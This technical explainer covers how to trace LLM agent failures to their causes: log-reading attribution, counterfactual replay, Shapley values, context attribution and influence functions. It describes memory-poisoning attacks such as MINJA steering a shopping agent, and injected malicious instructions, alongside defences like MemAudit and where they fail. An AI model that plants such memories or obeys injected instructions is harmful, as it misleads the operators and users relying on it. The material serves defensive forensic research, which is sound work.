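When a log doesn't show which origin is correct, a model should say so, but models often don't. Zhu and Pu instructed five models to name an origin only if the evidence singled one out. This reduced unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three of the models, but the other two still named an origin every time.

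*Audit Without Verification* (2026) reports a similar pattern in chains of agents that pass paperwork along. When a document was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first agent in the chain in 95% of cases. Its answers carried only 0.046 bits of the roughly 2.3 needed to identify the right agent, while a Claude model's answers carried 0.715 bits. The agents could have left the question blank but did so in only 0.2–0.3% of the cases they escalated. An operator who receives a confident answer from such a system should first check whether the answer ever varies between cases.

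### Blaming the model for a fault in memory

A wrong diagnosis can lead operators to repair the wrong component. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that they may retrain a model when they should have quarantined a memory. Retraining takes time and money, and it leaves the bad memory in place for the next session to load.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, tested automated investigators on 64 failures that a bad entry in shared memory had caused. They used the three log-reading methods from Who&When, which differ in how they present the log to a language model:

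| How the method reads the log | Blamed memory | Blamed the model | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Repeatedly halving the log | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| One step at a time | 0 | 0 | 64 |

Zhang and colleagues designed these methods to identify an agent and a step, so the methods were not built to decide between memory and model. A method that gives the same answer 64 times may also be following a default instead of using the evidence in each log. The experiment did not test human investigators.

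Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that auditing the model alone can't show whether corrupted memory caused the outputs, because a badly trained model with a clean memory could produce the same ones. The logs in their proof include the text that the agents retrieved, so an investigator can still compare each retrieved entry with a reliable source. In 59 of 65 cases in a related test, the agent cited the bad entry as its authority in its recorded reasoning, which is a good reason to check a cited entry before retraining anything. Ahad and colleagues also removed memory entries one at a time and reran the agents, which identified the responsible entry in 21 of 24 usable cases.

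Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to all of these methods on the grounds that reading a finished log can establish that an agent was exposed to an input, but not that the input influenced it. Even methods that define a cause as a step whose correction would change the outcome often have a model judge from the log whether the outcome would change, without making the correction.

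Collecting more logs doesn't remove the difficulty. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined how malicious content had reached agents in thousands of safety benchmark runs where the agents acted on it. In 84.9% of these runs, it had arrived in a response from an online service. But the benchmark delivered the content through a service in 84.6% of its labelled test cases, so the high share isn't evidence that agents are especially easy to mislead this way. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so there was no clear difference in either direction.

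Pakhomov and Nijkamp could locate the agent's first exposure in the logs for 97% of cases where the content came from a service, but for only 69% where it came from local files, memory or tool descriptions. Counting only the exposures visible in a log would therefore tend to underestimate the share that came through memory.

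## Testing influence by removing the input and replaying the decision

In *counterfactual replay*, an investigator runs a past step again with the suspect input removed or replaced to see what the agent does. This can test for influence, which reading a log can't establish. Cai and colleagues had a language model predict the result of such a rerun. Doing the rerun takes many more model calls than predicting its result, and a much fuller record of the original run.

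### Running the test

Suppose the investigator wants to know whether memory m1 affected claim c1, on which the agent dropped B. The test goes as follows:

1. Restore the context exactly as the model received it, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the message history.
2. Make a second version without the corrupted item and everything derived from it.
3. Disconnect the tools from the outside world, so that a replayed order doesn't buy anything.
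4. Have the same model, with the same settings, make the decision many times from each version.
5. Compare how often each version leads to the decision in question.

Restoring the context can be difficult. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested models on agent failures in a simulated online shop. Before changing anything, its software repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte. A real business can't run this check because its prices and stock have changed since, but it can use saved tool results instead. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence that takes a snapshot whenever a tool returns a result and replays the agent's next decision from there. The model can propose further tool calls during the replay, but the software doesn't execute them.

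Saved results cover only the requests the agent made in the original run. Without document D, the purchasing agent might ask B for a quote, and the log would contain no reply. The investigator would then have to stop the replay, simulate a reply or find B's price in other records.

The unaltered version has to run again too, because the recorded run is a single sample. Canale and Soulis call this control a placebo. They replayed 78 failures without changing anything, all on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. In 16 of the 78 cases, the agent succeeded in at least two of five replays. For 24 of 65 recorded successes, it failed in at least two of five unchanged replays. An investigator who compared an altered replay with the recorded outcome could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the alteration.

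*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a problem that the control also addresses. Rerunning an agent from an early step lets every later step come out differently by chance, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. If both versions restart at the same point, both are subject to this random variation.

The investigator also has to choose how far to continue the replay. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) resamples only the decision whose context has changed, because later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. That is enough for c1, but some effects take several steps to appear. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted documents one at a time from what a search agent had read and reran the rest of the search. In one example, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage naming Linda Lingle as the governor didn't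 mention her party, but the agent needed her name for its next search.

Across 23,322 deletions, a document's effect on the search was almost unrelated to whether the document alone helped a model answer the question (rank correlation −0.026). About 36% of the documents helped the search but not a model that read them alone. This share may be too high, since Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran each deletion only once and some of the differences could be due to chance. Even so, an investigator can't rule out a document's influence just because its content seems irrelevant to the outcome.

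### What to put in the gap

Deleting an item also shortens the context and moves the text after it. *MemCredit* (2026), which compares replays that differ in a single memory, cautions that its results may include effects of length and position. Replacing the item with neutral filler of the same length avoids this, but the model may react to the filler. For example, a note that a search found nothing might prompt another search. Trying two or three replacements would show whether the result depends on which one is used.

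The replacement also determines which question the test answers:

| What replaces document D | Question |
|---|---|
| Nothing | What would the agent have done if it had never read D? |
| D without the sentence about the certificate | What did the false statement change, given the rest of D? |
| D with the correct expiry date | What would the agent have done if D had been accurate? |

The correct date gives the agent a reason to keep B, so the last version could make D's effect look larger than deletion would. AgentSentry removes only passages that try to control the agent. It doesn't treat ordinary factual claims as attempts at control, so it would probably leave D unchanged.

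When the agent places order o1, its context also contains its shortlist, which omits B. If the investigator deletes only D and replays the order, the agent will probably choose A again because of the shortlist, and D will seem to have had no influence. The investigator can instead use the provenance graph to find and remove everything derived from D, or restart the agent without D from the step where it read D. Restarting doesn't require a complete graph, but it takes more computation and adds more random variation.

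### What counts as the same decision

Models rarely word an answer the same way twice, so comparing the full text would make almost every replay look different. AgentSentry compares only the tool and all its arguments, after standardising their format. An order for 100 parts and an order for 101 therefore count as different decisions.

For o1, the investigator mainly wants to know which supplier the agent chose. Shah's software lets the user define the outcome with a scoring function. Shah prefers fixed rules to a language model's judgement, which adds its own noise. The investigator should choose the rule before looking at the replays. An investigator who chooses it afterwards could compare supplier, quantity and delivery date, and one of them may well differ by chance.

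### How many runs are enough

Let *p* be the probability of the action with the item and *q* the probability without it. With *n* runs of each version, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of about √(2*v*/*n*), where *v* = *m*(1 − *m*) and *m* is the mean of *p* and *q*. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, *p* − *q* has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

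*n* ≈ 2 × 2.8² × *v*/(*p* − *q*)² ≈ 16*v*/(*p* − *q*)².

| Probability with the item | Probability without it | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 33 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 204 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | about 1,600 |

A few runs are enough when the item reverses the decision, although the formula is only rough for such small samples. AgentSentry replays each version once, which may suit a quick check for an attack that takes over the agent but can't distinguish a rate of 0.9 from one of 0.6. Canale and Soulis use five replays. Shah reports each rate with a Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works reasonably well for small samples. If all five replays end in the same action, the 95% Wilson interval for that action's rate still runs from 57% to 100%.

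Finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the item had no influence. With 33 runs of each version, a test would miss a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 about four times in five. An investigator who wants to rule out influence on an order should therefore report the largest effect consistent with the runs.

Testing many steps makes false alarms more likely. If D influenced none of the 17 exposed steps in a 20-step session, independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁷). Testing all 17 steps with 33 runs of each version would also take 1,122 model calls, even if every replay stopped after one decision.

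### Whether the item was necessary in one past decision

Suppose the agent chooses A with probability 0.9 when D is present and 0.6 when it is absent. Then D influences the choice, but the manufacturer may want to know whether this particular order would have gone to B without D.

Imagine 100 runs, each with its own random variation, and imagine that each could happen both with D and without it. With D, 90 of them choose A. Without D, 60 do. At least 30 of the 90 must therefore depend on D. At most 40 can, because only 40 runs choose B without D. The *probability of necessity* is the share of the 90 that would not have chosen A without D. It lies between 30/90 = 0.33 and 40/90 = 0.44. In general, when *p* is greater than *q*,

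(*p* − *q*)/*p* ≤ probability of necessity ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − *q*)/*p*.

These limits come from Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2013). *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) restates their limits for the share of all runs that depend on the cause, here 0.3 to 0.4. Dividing these by *p* gives the figures above. The calculation assumes *exogeneity*, meaning that nothing affected both the presence of D and the decision. Replay satisfies this because the investigator decides which version each run gets. The original order must also be a typical result of the version with D, so the replays must use the original model and keep the rest of the context the same.

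More replays make the estimates of *p* and *q* more precise, but reducing the range of 0.33 to 0.44 to a single value takes a further assumption. If D never changed a choice from A to B, which Tian and Pearl call *monotonicity*, the answer is exactly 0.33. This assumption might not hold here, since a warning about B's certificate could lead some runs to check it and then choose B. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of the causal structure can also narrow the range.

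### Using the recorded randomness

Replaying the decision can give a more precise answer if the operator saved the random numbers used in the original choice. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). One way to sample a token is to add a separate random number from a *Gumbel distribution* to the logarithm of each probability and pick the token with the highest total. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) uses this method for counterfactual questions. The investigator keeps the random numbers from the original run and changes only the probabilities.

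Suppose the agent chose between A and B in a single token, and the saved random numbers were 0.20 for A and 1.00 for B:

| Version | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With D | ln 0.9 + 0.20 = 0.09 | ln 0.1 + 1.00 = −1.30 | A |
| Without D | ln 0.6 + 0.20 = −0.31 | ln 0.4 + 1.00 = 0.08 | B |

D was necessary for this choice. If the random number for B had been 0.30, B's total without D would have been −0.62, and the agent would have chosen A with or without D. Over many runs in which the agent chose A with D present, a third would switch to B if D were removed. This fraction equals Tian and Pearl's lower limit because, with only two options, keeping the random numbers fixed rules out runs in which D prevented the agent from choosing A.

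The sharper answer assumes that the same random numbers would have applied without D. No experiment can check this, since nobody can observe the same moment both with D and without it. The results are also harder to interpret for longer outputs, because once the two versions differ by one token, a given random number may apply to a different choice in each. Shah likewise notes that sharing random numbers between replays is difficult once their contexts diverge. An operator also needs access to the sampling process, which it is most likely to have for a model it runs itself.

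Even identical requests can give different outputs. Shah notes that hosted models vary at temperature 0, which should make the model always choose the most probable token. Computers round the results of additions, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). Providers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of the calculations. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the later tokens depend on that choice. Some recent models don't accept a temperature setting. Shah's software therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original action. A local model did reproduce its runs exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed, the starting value for its random numbers.

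### When either of two inputs is enough

A *leave-one-out* test removes one item at a time, so, like NeuroTaint, it can miss two false inputs that make the same claim. Suppose the agent also read a second false page, E, and stored another memory, m3, saying that B's certificate had expired. If either memory alone is enough to make the agent drop B, each scores 0, and only removing both shows the effect.

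*Shapley values* divide the total effect by averaging what each item adds to every possible subset of the others. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, use them to trace the output of a language model to passages in its context. For item *i* among *n* items,

φ(*i*) = Σ |*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)!/*n*! × [*v*(*R* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*R*)],

where *R* runs over the subsets without *i*, and *v*(*R*) is the probability of the outcome when only the items in *R* are present. If either memory is enough, *v* is 0 with neither memory and 1 with one or both. For m1 this gives ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5, and m3 gets the same.

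| Test | Either memory is enough | Both memories are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove m1 only | 0 | 1 |
| Remove m3 only | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the agent needs both memories to drop B, leave-one-out counts the effect twice. Shah tested this case on a simulated agent whose run ended badly only if two steps both went wrong. The estimated Shapley values for those steps were 0.44 and 0.45, and the values for all steps summed to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91.

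An operator can't tell from a Shapley value of 0.5 what to delete. Deleting m1 solves the problem if both memories are needed, but not if either is enough. The operator can use the values to rank suspects, but still has to test a proposed deletion by rerunning the decision without those memories. Computing exact values also takes many reruns, because 20 memories have more than a million subsets, so researchers usually estimate the values by adding memories in random orders.

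An investigator who knows the root can remove all its descendants together, so copies of D can't mask one another. But E isn't a descendant of D, so if the investigator doesn't know about E, the replay will show that D made no difference. That result is correct while E's memory, m3, remains, but m1 would start to matter if someone deleted m3.

The model's weights can also contain a second copy of the input's content. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared how four methods ranked passages before and after models were trained on some of the same material. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was 0.36–0.43, where 1 means identical. A passage can support an answer and still score near zero if the model would have given that answer without it. The expiry date of B's certificate is unlikely to be in the training data,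 but a widely repeated false claim could be, and removing that claim from the context wouldn't reveal its effect.

### MemAudit

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combined leave-one-out replay with a search for memories that don't fit in with the rest. Their method starts from harmful actions that someone has already noticed. For each one, it deletes each retrieved memory in turn, replays the action and records how much the harm falls:

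influence score = harm in the original run − harm in the replay without the memory.

The harm is either 0 or 1, and the scores add up over all the harmful actions. For the anomaly score, a second model checks whether each memory contradicts others on similar subjects. MemAudit rescales both scores to a common range, weights the influence score at 0.6 and the anomaly score at 0.4, and removes the memories with the highest totals.

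Tan and colleagues tested it against MINJA, an attack that plants memories through ordinary conversations with the agent. In one setting, the memories made an agent give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions containing the word "food". In the other, they steered a shopping agent from toothbrushes to a particular product. The results for GPT-4o were:

| | Questions | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Share of memories poisoned | 20% | 15% |
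| Attack success before the clean-up | 70% | 83.3% |
| After random deletion of as many memories | 74% | 87.3% |
| After clean-up by influence score only | 32% | 48.3% |
| After clean-up by anomaly score only | 46% | 47.2% |
| After clean-up by both | 0% | 0% |

The perfect results depend on the weighting. When Tan and colleagues raised the influence score's weight from 0.6 to 0.8, attack success after the clean-up was 29% for questions and 31% for shopping. At 0.4, it was 34% and 36%. An operator investigating a different attack wouldn't know the best weight in advance. Tan and colleagues also report inconsistent results for the DeepSeek model, giving attack success after the clean-up as 10% in one place and 0% in another for the same share of poisoned memories.

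MemAudit failed when the poisoning was denser. In the question setting, attack success after the clean-up was 60% with 25% of memories poisoned and 90% with half poisoned. In the shopping setting, it was 86.7% with 24% poisoned. Tan and colleagues attribute this to poisoned memories supporting one another. Removing one changes little because others have the same effect, and a large group of consistent false memories no longer looks unusual. They suggest that rolling back the memory store or cleaning all of it may be more appropriate in such cases.

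In the purchasing case, the anomaly score might flag m1 if another memory listed B's certificate as valid. It would be less likely to flag m2, because "prefer A" doesn't contradict anything about the certificate.

### Cheaper attribution within one context

Replaying a decision for every item in a long context is slow. *Context attribution* methods try to find the passages responsible for an output with less computation. Many of them calculate how probable the recorded answer would be with parts of the context removed, instead of generating new answers. This avoids the random variation of sampling, but it measures the probability of only one exact wording.

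ContextCite (Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities. Each passage's score is its weight in that model. TracLLM divides the context into groups, scores them, discards the weaker ones and splits the rest until single passages remain. AttnTrace (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model's attention instead. It averages the five highest attention values in each passage and repeats this on 30 random samples of the context. The sampling helps because passages with the same effect would otherwise split the attention between them.

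The two teams tested these methods on documents averaging about 11,000 words, each with five copies of a malicious instruction. The table gives each method's precision and recall for the five passages it named:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.55 | 455.9 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 410.7 |
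| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 |

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy left the other four in place. ContextCite's time is high partly because the researchers gave it 500 altered contexts instead of its usual 64, to match TracLLM's cost. The last method gives the model one passage at a time and calculates the probability of the recorded answer. It works well here because each copy is enough to produce the answer, but it can fail if the answer depends on two passages together.

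Like Sightline, AttnTrace can use an open-weight model to examine a closed model's output. In a test with false passages, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer to 42% of questions. AttnTrace, using Llama 3.1 8B, then removed the five passages it ranked highest, and GPT-5 answered again. The rate fell to 4%, the same as without an attack. Because all five passages were removed at once, this also tests joint removal.

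More recent methods are faster still. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the investigator ask about one aspect of an action, such as where a reservation number came from. A small open-weight model compares the recorded action with an alternative that lacks that aspect and measures how sensitive the comparison is to each part of the log. This takes 2–3 seconds, compared with 10–16 for ContextCite and leave-one-out. A system combining three such models identified the right source in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model that read the log. The correct answers came from annotations, and Liu and colleagues distinguish their task from finding what caused the model's decision.

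In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate all the leave-one-out scores together. The number of model evaluations depends on the precision required but not on the length of the context. Their proof assumes that the output changes smoothly enough as parts of the input are gradually masked. They tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Even perfect estimates would have the same problem with redundancy, since the exact leave-one-out scores for m1 and m3 are both 0.

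Each of these methods examines the context of one output, but an investigator who knows that D is false has many later steps to check. Attribution can help the investigator choose which steps to replay first, such as those where D or m1 ranks highly. A low rank doesn't clear a step, because another copy of the same information may be masking the effect.

### Orders o1 and o2

To test o1, the investigator restarts the agent from the step where it read D, with and without D. The outcome is the choice of supplier. Without D, the agent may request the quote it never requested in the original run. If it does so in 48 of 50 runs without D and in none with D, the investigator has good evidence that D suppressed the request.

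The replay then needs B's price, so the investigator simulates several quotes. Suppose A charged $12 and the agent chose A in 90% of runs with D. The runs without D might give these results:

| B's simulated price | Runs without D that chose A | Probability that D was necessary for choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| $9.00 | 5% | 0.94–1.00 |
| $11.50 | 60% | 0.33–0.44 |
| $13.00 | 90% | 0–0.11 |

If B's price list from that week shows $9, the manufacturer can treat o1 as a result of D. If it shows $11.50, D made the choice of A more likely, but the order would probably have gone to A anyway.

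For o2, the investigator removes m2 from the context, keeps the saved stock results and runs the decision again. If the agent chooses A in all 20 runs with m2 and all 20 without it, the Wilson interval for each rate still extends down to 84%, so the runs alone cannot rule out a modest effect. The stock records are stronger evidence that m2 did not change the choice, because they show that only A could supply the part.

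## Influence functions and corrupted data that reached the model's weights

Replay measures the effect of text in the context window, but a company may also train a model on what its agent has done. Suppose the manufacturer *fine-tunes* the model (continues its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples) on three months of its purchasing agent's logs. In some of these examples, the agent drops B after reading document D. The new model may then avoid B even with an empty memory store and a clean context window, and deleting D, m1 and m2 won't change that.

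Training adjusts the model's *parameters*, or weights, to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the training examples. Each example affects the weights through its *gradient*, the rate at which the example's loss changes as each parameter changes. Influence functions can't trace an item that was only in the context window, because it has no training gradient. Tracing such an item requires replay or context attribution, like the method in *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), which attributes an agent's actions to parts of its interaction history.

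A provenance graph can show which training examples descend from D, but it can't separate their effects after training. The training run used every example to produce one set of weights, so any example could have affected anything the new model does. Measuring the influence of the suspect examples requires retraining the model without them. An *influence function* estimates the result of that retraining without doing it.

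An investigator who already knows which examples to remove can retrain the model once without them and use it to check any number of later outputs. For a small fine-tuning job, this may be the simplest approach. Influence functions are more useful when retraining takes a lot of compute, or when the investigator has one bad output and thousands of training examples that might have caused it.

### Deriving the formula

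Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over *n* training examples:

*R*(θ) = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ).

Now give one example, *z*, a small extra weight ε, and let θ_ε minimise *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ). The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

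∇*R*(θ_ε) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ_ε) = 0.

Differentiate this with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term becomes *H* · dθ_ε/dε, where the *Hessian* *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *R* at θ̂. The second becomes ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂), because everything still multiplied by ε vanishes. Rearranging gives

dθ_ε/dε = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

By the chain rule, the loss on a test example then changes at the rate

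*I*(*z*, *z*_test) = −∇*L*(*z*_test, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

Each example starts with a weight of 1/*n*, so removing *z* means setting ε to −1/*n*:

change in test loss ≈ −*I*/*n* = (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*z*_test, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

If the two gradients point the same way, training on *z* also lowers the test loss, so removing *z* should raise it. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the average loss is nearly flat, because the other examples barely constrain the parameters there.

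In Koh and Liang's convention, a positive score means that extra weight on *z* raises the test loss. Other researchers drop the minus sign from the formula, so an investigator who deletes the highest-scoring examples without checking the convention may delete the most helpful ones. The direction of the effect also depends on the test example. Removing the bad training examples should lower the loss on a correct statement about B and raise the loss on the model's false statement that B is ineligible.

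The derivation assumes that training reached the exact minimum and that the average loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). It also treats removing an example as a very small change.

### A one-parameter example

Suppose a model with one parameter, θ, predicts how many days B takes to deliver. The loss on a record of *z* days is ½(*z* − θ)². The best θ is the average of the records, the gradient is θ − *z*, and *H* is 1. Of 100 records, 99 average 5 days and the other is a false record of 20 days, so θ̂ is 5.15. The test example is a later delivery that took 4 days.

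The formula estimates that removing the false record changes θ by (5.15 − 20)/100 = −0.1485. Retraining gives an average of 5, a change of −0.15. The gradient on the test example is 5.15 − 4 = 1.15, so the estimated change in test loss is 1.15 × (−0.1485) = −0.171. The actual change is ½(1²) − ½(1.15²) = −0.161.

The estimate is much worse if there are only five records, four averaging 5 days and one giving 20:

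| | 100 records | 5 records |
|---|---|---|
| θ with the false record | 5.15 | 8 |
| θ after retraining without it | 5 | 5 |
| Estimated θ without it | 5.0015 | 5.6 |
| Actual change in test loss | −0.161 | −7.5 |
| Estimated change in test loss | −0.171 | −9.6 |

With five records, the test loss starts at 8, so the formula predicts a loss of −1.6 after removing the false record, which is impossible for a squared error. That record is a fifth of the data, so removing it is too large a change for a straight-line estimate.

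### Approximating the inverse Hessian

A model with *p* parameters has a Hessian with *p*² entries. For 7 billion parameters that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers, far too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix. For each test example, they find the vector *s* = *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*_test) by solving *Hs* = ∇*L*(*z*_test) step by step, then multiply *s* by the gradient of every training example. Each step needs only the product of *H* with a vector, which costs about as much to compute as a gradient. A faster version picks one training example *i* at random at each step and updates

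*s* ← ∇*L*(*z*_test) + *s* − *H*ᵢ*s*,

where *H*ᵢ is the Hessian of that example's loss. If the loss is scaled suitably, the average result approaches the right *s*. An investigator tracing forward from a known false example can reverse the order, computing *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*) once and multiplying it by the gradient of each later output.

Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For a neural network with 2,616 parameters, the estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the retraining results across the 100 most influential examples, although they restarted training from the existing parameters instead of from scratch. They also used the method to trace errors in a model that predicts hospital readmission. They had left only four children in its training data, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model misjudged many other children.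 For one of these errors, the four children each had 30–40 times as much influence as the next most influential training example. Inspecting the model's coefficients hadn't revealed the problem, because 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.

Larger models needed coarser approximations. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, compresses each gradient into a much shorter vector by random projection. EK-FAC approximates each layer's part of the Hessian by combining smaller matrices, and Grosse and colleagues used it in 2023 to apply influence functions to large language models for the first time.

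Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, tested TRAK and EK-FAC against actual retraining. They removed random subsets of the training data, retrained the model without each one, and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. When they removed 1% of the data used to fine-tune the language model Gemma-2B, neither method did better than guessing. For a small image classifier, the correlation was about 0.25.

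### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, MAGIC, does without the Hessian. It gives each training example a weight of 1 and treats the whole training run as a function from these weights to the final model's output. The derivative with respect to an example's weight is that example's exact influence. MAGIC computes it by going backward through training:

1. It calculates how the output depends on the final parameters.
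2. It loads the parameters and the batch of examples from the last training step, and records how each example's weight affected the output through that step.
3. It works out how the output depends on the parameters one step earlier, and repeats the process back to the start.

The method predicts the effect of removing several examples by adding up their derivatives and reversing the sign. Training need not be convex or reach a minimum, but it must be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights given to the training examples changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so developers have to modify them first.

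MAGIC's predictions correlated with the results of retraining at 0.97 for Gemma-2B and 0.96 for the image classifier, again with 1% of the data removed. Analyzing each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so MAGIC is worth using to find examples that nobody suspected, but an investigator who already knows the suspect examples would do better to retrain without them.

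Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the cost of examining many outputs. One backward pass can measure a weighted combination of outputs, and their method, SPELL, chooses informative combinations and estimates the individual influences from them. They compared it with MAGIC on 500 outputs, using 100 backward passes instead of 500:

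| Model | Method | Correlation, 1% removed | Correlation, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | MAGIC | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| Image classifier | SPELL | 0.454 | 0.371 |
| Fine-tuned language model | MAGIC | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned language model | SPELL | 0.545 | 0.549 |

SPELL was about half as accurate as MAGIC but still beat the other low-compute methods. The language model had 92 million parameters and was fine-tuned on 2,048 examples, so MAGIC's nearly perfect score comes from a much smaller fine-tuning job than most companies would run.

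### Whether the estimates answer the right question

Neural networks violate the assumptions behind the original formula because their loss has many low points and developers usually stop training before reaching one. In 2020, Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates for neural networks often failed to predict the results of retraining, and called the estimates fragile.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources:

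- Retraining starts from fresh parameters, while the formula describes a change near the existing ones.
- In practice, researchers add a *damping* term to make the Hessian invertible, which also keeps the estimate close to the existing parameters.
- Retraining a half-trained model also shows the effect of further training, which has nothing to do with the removed example.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
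- The software only approximates the inverse Hessian.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a different target, the *proximal Bregman response function*, which describes the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to its current ones. Influence functions matched this target well even where they failed to predict the results of retraining. Bae and colleagues argue that the estimates give "accurate answers to a different question", and that these answers are still useful for finding mislabelled examples.

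This defence helps an investigator who wants a list of suspicious training examples. It helps less when the manufacturer wants to know whether the model would have avoided B if it had never trained on D's descendants, because that question is about retraining.

Retraining twice on the same data can produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so their predictions apply to the particular model in use. If researchers leave the randomness in, retraining is a noisy benchmark. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) cautions that a method that matches this benchmark more closely won't necessarily find better examples.

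### Near-duplicates and false facts

Suppose the fine-tuning data has twenty examples in which the agent drops B because of its certificate. As with leave-one-out replay, even a perfect estimate for each example could be close to zero, and adding up the estimates would wrongly suggest that removing all twenty would do nothing. The tests above would rarely reveal this problem, since a random 1% of the data would almost never include all twenty. Gunn (2026) also objects in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that random removals may not represent the removal of many closely related examples.

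Gunn's alternative also uses higher-order derivatives, which describe how examples interact. The software computes a compact record during training and can later predict the effect of deleting any small set of examples. Gunn proved that the error can be made as small as desired, though the computing resources needed grow roughly with the inverse square of the error. The proof assumes that the output isn't too sensitive to small changes in the training data, which Gunn has checked only in a few experiments with a minimal language model, microgpt. Until such a method works at scale, the safer test is to use the provenance graph to find all of D's descendants in the training data and retrain without any of them.

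False facts are a hard case for influence functions. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the methods find the right training text when researchers already know what it is. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern. If only the model trained with those sentences learned the fact or pattern, the sentences should get the highest influence scores. On average, the top-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern itself. The paper also cites earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring documents in only 30–55% of cases. In other work it cites, BM25, a standard keyword search, found the supporting text better than an influence method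 did.

An investigator looking for the source of a false statement should therefore start with a text search of the training data. Influence scores may help find examples that the search misses, such as ones where the agent chooses A without giving a reason.

Finding influential examples also doesn't ensure that deleting them will fix the model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how often four fine-tuned language models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the training examples and retrained each model after deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight. The effects were unstable and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Keeping the questions and rewriting the answers had larger and more lasting effects, and worked better on the selected examples than on random ones. This suggests the manufacturer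 might do better to correct the examples about B than to delete them, although Luo and colleagues tested declining to answer and refusing unsafe requests, not false facts.

Since attribution methods can disagree, an investigator could pick the one that gives a convenient answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out this risk and warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete view.

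### Agents that learn from their own episodes

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards some attempts more than others, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The model trains on its own attempts, called episodes or *rollouts*, so one bad episode can change which data it collects next.

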